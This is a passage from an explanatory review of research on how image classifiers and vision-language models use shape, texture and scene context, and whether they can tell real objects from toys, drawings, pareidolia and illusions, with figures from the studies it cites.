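People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks followed texture more often than shape. A separate group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore shape and go by texture.

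Different training images can change a network's preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer helped to predict the label. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the network's design had not forced it to rely on texture. Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on texture because it predicts the label well. A modified ResNet-50 that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

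### Scores of newer models

The four networks in the original test date from 2012 to 2015. Newer kinds of model follow shape more often. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape bias of about 60% for a large version of CLIP. This version is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others, a method called attention.

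The same study tested vision-language models that answer questions in words. When they had to choose a label from a list, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, so all of them followed shape more often than texture, but none came close to the human level. The models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

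Gavrikov and colleagues also moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt, with little effect on how often it gave one of the two valid answers. The images were the same, so the model's embeddings must have contained information about both shape and texture. Its shape bias under any one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what it can detect.

Gavrikov and colleagues add that the only models known to match the human level of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models, which learn to model images as well as or instead of labelling them, favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks. The balance between shape and texture varied considerably between objects.

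### Removing one cue at a time

Recent critics argue that the original test exaggerated the networks' dependence on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so more of the image supports the texture label. The texture also contains pieces of shape, such as the round faces in a pattern of clocks. The icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

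They instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt global shape, they cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified photographs from the same 16 categories as in the cue-conflict test. The table shows the share of original accuracy each kept.

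| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like the basic ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Baker and colleagues had identified the same cue with their scrambled silhouettes. CLIP came closest to people in every column except the last, where it was within a few percentage points.

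The columns are hard to compare because the changes differ in strength. By the team's own measures, a nearly identical filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 tiles leaves only about 18% of its shape. The larger loss of accuracy after shuffling may be partly due to this heavier damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparing people with networks within a column is safer. When texture was weakened, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so that network seems to rely on texture more than people do.

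In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the formula as well as the images. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, although the second is far better at using both. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, even if it is no better at recognising shape. Kim and colleagues also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained.

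Their own test presents each cue separately. It uses ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 0.5. The average scores for the shape images and the texture images measure the network's sensitivity to each cue.

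Texture accounted for 0.49 of the combined sensitivity of a standard ResNet-50, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues also found a consistent preference for shape in two newer families of vision transformer, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels).

The two figures for ResNet-50 can both be right, because the new test measures how well a network uses each cue alone, while the old one measures which cue it follows when the two conflict. A network could recognise plain sofas and leopard skin equally well and still label a leopard-print sofa a jaguar.

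### How the parts fit together

This evidence still doesn't show that the older networks recognise an object by its whole outline. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, ran a larger version of the scrambled-silhouette test, using silhouettes of animals. They split each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. They called the results "Frankensteins" because the parts were right but in the wrong places.

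The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks, according to York University, where Elder works. Changes to the networks' design and training meant to make them more brain-like did not help. Elder suggested that networks would have to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects to become as sensitive as people to how parts are arranged.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that some newer networks do have much of this sensitivity. They criticise the Frankenstein method because flipping half of a symmetrical animal changes little, and because a black silhouette can hide small changes in arrangement. Their images work like anagrams. An image generator paints 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network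 that only collects local features has no basis for naming them differently.

A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on about one in 81 pairs, or 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, and the best models approached the human score.

Two of the models are vision transformers of the same basic design and size, with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (about 76% and 75%). The one trained on ImageNet's labels scored 23.61% on the anagrams, while SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, scored 77.78%. How a model is trained evidently matters a great deal, but text isn't essential, since a DINOv2 model trained without it scored 61.11%.

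Networks restricted to small patches of the image scored between 1.38% and 5.5%, so the joins between tiles do not reveal the answer. Doshi and colleagues also changed the attention steps in the DINOv2 model. The score collapsed when they let each patch draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially if they did this in the middle layers, but it hardly changed when they let each patch draw only on more distant ones. The model was evidently comparing widely separated parts of the picture.

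Shape bias would have been a poor predictor of this ability. Training on repainted photographs had raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, but the same method made little or no difference to the anagram score, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

### Plain and printed cutouts

The claim that networks recognise objects by shape is therefore wrong about the older convolutional networks. They mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, and relied on pieces of contour when they used shape. The claim is closer to the truth for newer models trained on images and text. The likely response to a cardboard hawk depends on the kind of network and the kind of cardboard.

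A plain black cutout offers only its shape, and VGG-19 put the right name in its top five guesses for just 7 of 20 animal silhouettes, so it may well miss a black cardboard hawk. Brown card might be harder still, given how much the score fell when the silhouettes were red or white. The network might also respond to the material, as it did when it labelled glass animals as glass kitchenware. It could then call the hawk a "carton", which is one of ImageNet's labels, and so make the opposite mistake from the one critics describe.

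A printed cutout, which adds the feathers, should be easier to recognise than a plain one. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) comes closest to a direct comparison, testing networks on the same objects drawn in colour, without colour and as black silhouettes. According to Baker and colleagues' summary, the networks named 80–90% of the coloured drawings, about 70% of those without colour and about 40% of the silhouettes. At those rates, a printed hawk would be about twice as likely as a plain one to fool a network of that period.

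If a network labels the printed hawk "hawk", we can't tell whether it used shape or texture, because both match that label. To find out, someone would have to print goose feathers on a hawk-shaped card, or hawk feathers on a goose-shaped one. As a check on their main test, which used style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues cut object shapes out of photographs of the wrong texture and placed them on white. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly than in the main test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model's shape bias rose as the background texture became less prominent. A mismatched cutout on a bare table should therefore lead networks to rely on shape more than the original cue-conflict images did, leaving aside any effect of the kitchen itself.

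Newer models such as SigLIP would probably recognise the plain hawk more often, because they can use the arrangement of its parts. This is an inference, since the anagram pictures had painted surfaces and weren't bare silhouettes. Arrangement matters especially for birds. Baker and colleagues note that animals often have similar local features and differ more in proportions, such as the length of the neck compared with the body, which was supposed to separate hawks from geese at Altenberg. But even a network that measured proportions perfectly could not identify which bird the reversible dummy represented, because a single photograph does not show its direction of travel.

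## Does the surrounding scene change what a network reports?

In 2018 the optics researcher Janelle Shane found that Microsoft's image-tagging service reported sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) gives several examples, including one photograph that Shane searched closely without finding a sheep. The service also mislabeled real animals in unusual places, tagging sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and goats that had climbed trees as birds.

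These mistakes show that networks use context. But Shane used two systems and collected striking mistakes without counting the correct answers, so the examples can't show how often the scene changes a label. Some also involve more than the scene. For instance, a network mistook orange-painted sheep for flowers, but the paint had changed the sheep themselves. Controlled experiments confirm that the scene matters, although it usually doesn't override a clear view of the object.

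### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

For a proper test, the team used images from camera traps, which take a picture when heat or motion triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The 57,868 images came from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The team trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites with a similar mix of animals.

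The classifier got 19.1% of the images wrong at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. When the team trained and tested on pictures cropped closely around each animal, the errors fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5. The rest of the gap could come from the strip of background inside the crop, or from differences in lighting and cameras. Detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, had a smaller drop in performance, scoring about 77 out of 100 at the familiar sites and 71 at the new ones.

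### The same object on different backgrounds

A more direct test keeps the object and changes only what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They used nine broad classes, such as bird, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were:

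| Image | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% |

The second row is a control for the odd edges that cutting and pasting leaves, which might confuse a network whatever the background shows. Both the second and third rows have these edges, so the 6-point difference between them measures the effect of the background's content. This difference ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

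An average doesn't show how much a particular background can mislead a network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network report the background's class instead of the object's. They also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed, and these networks were still right 40–50% of the time. Backgrounds evidently contain a lot of information about the label, and ordinary training rewards a network for using it.

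The more accurate networks in the comparison got more information from backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds also tended to reduce their accuracy less. Training on objects with random backgrounds further reduced dependence on the scene. It raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked whether the damage grows as the background becomes less suitable. They needed a measure of how unrelated two labels are, and took it from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier has a separate list of weights for each label, and labels for similar-looking things tend to have similar lists. For labels *i* and *j* with weight lists *u*, the distance is:

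distance = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so lists that point the same way have a distance of 0. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They then removed the original objects from 1,137 scenes and pasted in others, ranging from objects closely related to the original to objects as unlike it as possible.

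Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 models tested, including CLIP. It was between 9 and 19 points lower for the worst-matched objects than for the best-matched ones. The steady decline depends on this visual measure of distance. The curves looked quite different when distance was based on the meanings of the labels, using a dictionary-like hierarchy or CLIP's text embeddings.

In a minority of scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became less suitable. Nature scenes were mainly responsible for the decline in the others, while rooms and other human settings more often produced the rise. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. A network's response to the hawk on the kitchen table is therefore hard to predict, because the kitchen might make the network less likely to report a hawk but could also make the hawk stand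 out.

They also looked inside one vision transformer to see how it processed the objects it missed. In some cases, many of the image patches supported the right label, but the network's final answer was wrong. A procedure that used the patches again corrected some of these errors and raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though the team tested it on the same images they had used to develop it. In most of the extra errors in badly matched scenes, however, few patches supported the right label.

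### An elephant in the living room

An out-of-place object can also change how a network labels the things around it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading object detector often missed the elephant, and labelled it a chair in one position. The detector also relabelled a chair in the room as a couch and stopped detecting a cup and some books.

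To see how common this was, they moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. By a fairly loose standard, the detector's results for the original objects changed at 20.6% of the positions, but often the pasted object was covering one of those objects. When they counted only positions where it covered none, the figure fell to 4.5%. Effects at a distance therefore occur, but much less often than the living-room example suggests.

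Some of these effects may have little to do with whether an elephant belongs in a living room. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for an object and discards all but the highest-scoring one. If the pasted object removes that box, a discarded one can reappear, and the change can spread from box to box. Detectors also mix an object's features with those of its surroundings. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but also blacking out everything around the cat inside the box changed the label to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog".

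Tsotsos said in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that by the top of such a network "you have everything connected to everything". A feature in one corner can then interfere with a label in another. He argued that people also get confused at first glance, but they notice the confusion and look again.

### What the wrong scene does to people

People depend on context too, at least when they have only a moment to look. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, separated several kinds of context that a change of background mixes together. They used a 3D simulator of furnished apartments to make 15,773 images of objects from 36 categories, in six conditions:

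- Normal (2,309 images): the object is in its usual place.
- No context (2,309): grey or random dots replace everything around the object.
- Gravity (2,934): the object floats 25 centimetres above where it belongs.
- Co-occurrence (1,453): the object is somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom.
- Gravity and co-occurrence (910): the object floats in an unlikely place.
- Size (5,858): the object is two, three or four times its normal size.

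About 400 people took part in each experiment. They saw a box marking where the object would be, then saw the image for a fifth of a second, and named the object by typing any word they liked. They did better with a normal scene than with none, and each kind of violation lowered their accuracy. Small objects that floated in unlikely places were much harder to recognise than objects with no surroundings. Enlarging an object lowered accuracy because the object was then out of proportion to the room, even though its size should have made it easier to see.

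CRTNet, the team's own network, processes the object and the scene separately and then combines them. Its accuracy varied across the six conditions and two object sizes much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.89. Three other networks had correlations between 0.36 and 0.73.

Bomatter and colleagues also compared people and networks on an older set of photographs with objects pasted into them. The figures below are for objects about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

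| | Matching scene | Very little scene | Mismatched scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.6% | 38.9% | 22.3% |
| CRTNet | 81.4% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| CATNet | 46.5% | 22.1% | 10.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.3% | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| DenseNet | 42.3% | 46.4% | 39.7% |

A mismatched scene cut people's accuracy by more than half compared with a matching one. CRTNet and CATNet also lost about half their accuracy or more. DenseNet lost little, but its input contained only the object and a few surrounding pixels. When the objects were about four times as wide, people's accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 59.0%. The scene has the most influence when the object is hard to make out, which is when relying on the scene makes the most sense.

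### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of a network misled by context is probably fictional. Researchers are said to have trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. It worked perfectly, even on photographs held back for testing, but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

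Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for the source of the tank story and found retellings going back to the early 1990s, but no original report. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. In some, the network relied on the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. In a version told by N. Katherine Hayles, the network had to distinguish real tanks from plywood cutouts, a task similar to telling a real hawk from a cardboard one.

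Branwen traces the story to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier. Fredkin said at the talk that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dark, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

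The talk may have concerned a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a 1964 paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Related work from the same project used a processing step that removed absolute brightness, so the system may not have been able to make the famous mistake of relying on it.

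In a similar story, a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. That network existed, but Branwen points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. He accepts that biased training data causes real errors, but thinks a modern network would be unlikely to learn brightness alone. Developers usually vary the brightness of training images and start with a network that has already learned about edges and shapes from a large image collection.

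Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, later deliberately recreated the tank story. They took an existing CLIP model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The fine-tuned model perfectly separated tanks from forests in a sample of 30 training images. On 30 images in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, the separation disappeared, and most of the images at the "tank" end of the model's scale had no tank in them.

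The company's post gives no accuracy figures and advertises its own remedy. It still weakens one of Branwen's reasons, because CLIP had learned from a vast number of images and apparently relied on brightness anyway. But Leask and colleagues built the flaw into their data and knew where to look for it, so they did not show that a careful team would make the mistake by accident.

### Asking a model whether something is there

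Researchers can test this more directly with vision-language models by asking whether a particular object is in the picture. Context can lead a model to miss an object that doesn't belong in the scene, or to report one that would fit but isn't there.

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions about unexpected objects that were present and 1,000 about expected objects that were absent, using photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. To find the unexpected objects, they told GPT-5 in words which larger objects a photograph contained, asked whether a smaller object would be there too, and kept the ones for which GPT-5 wrongly said no. They used CLIP to choose absent objects that suited the scene.

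| Model | Unexpected objects found | Absent objects correctly denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (a detector) | 91.7% | 55.1% |

The systems that found more of the unexpected objects also reported more objects that weren't there, so part of the difference between them is how readily they report an object. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

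It is less certain how much of the difficulty comes from context. In a pilot with 50 pairs of questions, four models scored between 96 and 100 on objects that suited the scene and about 60 on objects chosen to mislead. The questions in each pair used the same photograph but asked about different objects, so context may not explain the whole gap, although Li and colleagues conclude that it does. For one photograph of a baseball field, the question changed from a baseball bat to a vehicle, and a vehicle in the background could be harder to see in any setting. Comparing objects of similar size reduces this problem a little. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in an older test and 84.3% of those in the new one.

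Some objects labeled absent may also be present in the photograph. *DASH* (2025) shows four photographs from that older test in which the object is visible but the official answer is "no". Li and colleagues checked 300 of their own questions by hand and found errors in 2%, too few to explain the results.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, compared photographs of the same object with and without the things that usually appear with it. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one if the picture showed a street. Bird feeders misled another model, LLaVA, about birds more often than any other cue did.

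All five models tested were more likely to report an object when a typical companion object was present, whether or not the reported object was there. Qwen3.5, the newest, found 96.9% of objects in COCO photographs when the companion was present and 86.4% when it was not. It falsely reported absent objects in 6.8% of photographs with the companion and 0.3% of those without. These figures lean towards the worst case, because the method tries many possible companions for each object and keeps the one with the largest effect.

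When Hosseini and colleagues instructed Qwen2-VL to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, its rate of false reports in suggestive scenes rose from 9.5% to 16.4%. Asking it to describe the picture first lowered the rate to 4.0%, but it then missed more of the real objects that lacked their usual surroundings. Li and colleagues got a modest improvement by retraining Qwen3-VL on 600 questions. The model correctly reported 89.8% of absent objects as absent, up from 84.7%, but its detection rate for unexpected objects rose by only about one percentage point.

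### Which object, or whether it is real

Networks do use context. Moving an unchanged object to another scene often changes the label, in both old classifiers and much newer models. Critics still have a point when they say that anyone in the kitchen can see that the hawk is cardboard, and a classifier can't. Both observations can be true because a viewer can learn two different things from a scene.

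A scene can suggest what kind of object something is. A blurred brown shape is more likely to be a hawk if it is in the sky, and a loaf of bread if it is on a table. A scene can also suggest whether a recognisable object is real. If the shape on the table is clearly a hawk, standing still among the cups, it is probably a model or a cutout. The viewer then doubts that it is alive, but not that it has the form of a hawk.

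The experiments show networks using scenes to choose between kinds of object, but give no evidence that networks use scenes to judge whether an object is real. As in the earlier example with the cup, a kitchen can lower the score for "hawk" whether the bird is cardboard or alive. The systems mislabelled Shane's indoor sheep and the cows on the beach even though they were real animals.

Asking a vision-language model whether there is a hawk in the picture doesn't show whether it can tell a real hawk from a likeness either, since "yes" is a reasonable answer for a cutout. A model that could answer "real" or "fake" might still base its answer on something irrelevant, like the network in Hayles's version of the tank story, which supposedly sorted plywood tanks from steel ones by the clouds.

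Training on random backgrounds, the usual remedy for too much reliance on context, may work against what the critics want. Xiao, Bersch and Rosenfeld and their colleagues pasted objects into new scenes, so every object was, in a sense, a cutout, and they counted a network as correct if it named the object. Training on random backgrounds likewise rewards a network for reporting "bird" wherever the bird appears. That helps with a real bird in an odd place, but it also teaches the network to ignore the mismatch that would make a person suspect cardboard.

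## Can vision models tell an object from a picture, toy or statue of it?

Researchers can use CLIP to test whether a vision model can tell an object from its likeness, because CLIP compares an image with any written description, such as "a dog" or "a statue of a dog". In the 2025 study *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Itay Cohen, Ethan Fetaya and Amir Rosenfeld found that CLIP's best accuracy with written descriptions was 81%. A simple calculation with CLIP's embeddings raised the accuracy to about 95%, so the embeddings contain more information about the difference than the 81% result reflects.

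They tested ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP from 2021. Much newer models still make many mistakes about reflections and occasional mistakes about very easy pictures, but the tests that show this also measure other skills, such as counting.

### The Real or Lookalike images

The team collected about 1,200 images, roughly 500 of real objects and 700 of likenesses, and called the collection Real or Lookalike (RoLA). It covers twelve kinds of animal, from cats to scorpions, as well as bikes, cars, houses and aeroplanes. The likenesses are toys, sculptures, drawings and examples of pareidolia, in which a chance pattern looks like something familiar. The team varied colour and material within each category so that, for example, a model could not pick out the alligator statues by one typical colour.

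CLIP turns each image and each piece of text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Training pulls an image's embedding towards that of its caption, so the embedding of a dog photograph ends up close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the fraction in Bersch and colleagues' distance formula. The numerator is the sum of the products of the two embeddings' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

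For each picture in the dog category, the team compared the image with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a real dog" and "an image of an object that looks like a dog", and took the more similar one as CLIP's answer. CLIP therefore only had to distinguish real dogs from lookalikes, because both descriptions already named the category.

This pair of descriptions produced the 81%. A program that always answered "likeness" would score about 58%, because 700 of the 1,200 images are likenesses. Small changes in wording could remove most of CLIP's advantage over that score. Its accuracy fell to 65% when the first description was just "an image of" the animal or object, and to 58% when the description was only the name.

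### From real to likeness in one step

The team then looked for the difference in the image embeddings themselves, in three steps:

1. For each category, average the embeddings of the likenesses and, separately, those of the real objects.
2. Subtract the real average from the likeness average. The result is a direction, a list of 512 numbers that leads from real dogs, say, to likenesses of dogs.
3. To test one category, average the directions from the other 15, so that no picture from the tested category affects the result.

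An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows how this works:

| Category | Average real object | Average likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (5, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| horses | (3, 2) | (4, 4) | (1, 2) |

The average of the two differences is (0, 2). The first numbers cancel out because they are opposites for dogs and horses, while the second number stays positive because likenesses raise it in both categories.

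Now take two cat pictures that weren't used to calculate the direction. If the picture of a real cat has the embedding (4, 1), its similarity to the direction is 2 / (4.12 × 2), or 0.24. If the picture of a toy cat has the embedding (3, 4), its similarity is 8 / (5 × 2), or 0.80. A rule that calls anything above 0.5 a likeness gets both right.

On the real embeddings, the direction alone was right 88% of the time, without any written description. Mixing it with the embedding of a single description worked best, with about three-quarters of the weight on the direction.

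| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "likeness" | about 58% |
| Similarity to one description of the real object | 69% |
| Choice between two descriptions | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| One description mixed with the direction | about 95% |

The last few percentage points may come partly from tuning. The team tried several thresholds for the direction and several mixing weights, and reported the best of each. They probably chose these settings on the same images they used for scoring, because they give accuracy over all the images and mention a separate validation set only for a later experiment. Choosing one threshold for 1,200 images can't raise a score by much, and the 81% was also the best of several attempts, so the order of the methods is probably right. The 95% is likely to be somewhat too high.

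The later experiment avoids this problem. The team searched Conceptual 12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, for the five pictures closest to each description, and paid people to judge whether each one showed a real object. For "a photo of a real" animal or object, 66% of the results were real. Shifting the description's embedding towards "real" raised this to 83%. For the bare name, the shift raised it from 23% to 78%. Searches for likenesses improved less, and even with the best wording they found likenesses only 72% of the time.

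None of these experiments involved retraining CLIP. The direction is a difference between averages, and it worked on categories that were not used to compute it, so the information must already have been in the embeddings. Classifying with written descriptions made poor use of that information. This supports Zhou and Firestone's warning about judging a system by the answers available to it, although here the right answer was available and the problem was how the question was worded.

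### What the direction might be measuring

The direction could be measuring something other than whether an object is real, because a drawing differs from a photograph in its lines, colours and shading, whatever it depicts. The published accuracy combines drawings with toys, statues and pareidolia, so it doesn't show how well CLIP does on photographs of toys and statues alone, which are harder.

The setting is another possible cue. People tend to photograph toys indoors or on plain backgrounds and wild animals outdoors. The team lists material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting among the things they varied, but not the background. One of their examples may reflect this problem. A captioning program first described a picture as a 3D rendering of a chameleon on a white background. After the team shifted the picture's embedding slightly towards "real", the program described a species on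 a branch. The branch may have been in the picture, but the shift may also have moved the caption towards settings where people photograph real chameleons.

The study therefore meets one of the two conditions for refuting the likeness claim, because it tested kinds of object that were not used to find the direction. It did not meet the other condition, which was to match the backgrounds. It also included no birds and does not mention flat cutouts, so a cardboard hawk would be both a new category of object and a new kind of likeness.

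### Faces in things

An electrical outlet can look like a face, but people know at once that it isn't one. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* cites brain recordings in which the brain's response to such an object at first resembles its response to a face, but is corrected within about a quarter of a second.

Face detectors mostly don't make the initial mistake of seeing a face in an object. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 pictures of objects in which people see faces and tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, on them. The two versions scored 7.9% and 2.8% in average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the marked faces with fewer false alarms.

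Training on animal faces made the detector respond to many more of these objects. The table compares it with the same amount of extra training on human faces, and with training on the illusory faces themselves:

| Extra training | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces close about half the gap between the first and last rows. That is true of the larger version, but the figure for the smaller one is nearer 30%. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because they evolved to notice animals' faces as well as human ones. The detector originally missed most of the likenesses because they fell outside the narrow range of faces it had learned, not because it could tell a face from a likeness. Similarly, VGG-19 avoided mistaking a glass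 otter for a real one by labelling it an oxygen mask.

Models that answer in words behave differently. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used the same pictures to test six older or smaller models, including two versions of CLIP. Each model had to label the face-like part of a picture as a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face or none of these. Three of the models chose "human" for 45% to 56% of the 3,408 pictures in which people had judged the illusory face to be something other than human. RetinaFace, by contrast, reported a face in about 1% of all the pictures.

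To see whether the face-like pattern was responsible, Chen and colleagues repeated the question for 400 of the pictures with three controls. One was a piece of background from the same photograph, one was the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and one was a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often five of the models answered "human":

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
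|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave the same answer for about half of the face-like regions, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the pattern. Qwen2-VL also gave that answer for every plain patch. When the team asked it to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person in each.

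LLaVA-1.5's answers depended as much on the wording of the prompt as on the picture. When the list of categories included "human" instead of "a human face", the model chose it for 11% of the face-like regions and 17% of the backgrounds. When the prompt added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, it answered "human" for 96% of the regions and for every plain patch.

These results show that a model's answer can have little to do with the object shown, but not that the models mistook outlets for people. "A human face" is a reasonable description of a smiling pattern in wood, and the options didn't include "looks like a face but isn't one". The Real or Lookalike test used the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and its accuracy there also depended heavily on wording.

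### Real and imitation illusions

Optical illusions can be used to test directly whether a model distinguishes how something looks from how it is. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) pairs 28 pictures of such illusions with 28 imitations. In an imitation of the Ebbinghaus illusion, the surrounding circles remain, but the circle that looks bigger really is bigger.

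They asked each model which circle appears bigger and which one actually is bigger. On the real illusions, with no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the pictures and Claude 3.5 for 61%. The most common answers from 52 human volunteers were correct on both questions for 62.5% of the pictures they saw, so the models seemed to understand illusions about as well as people.

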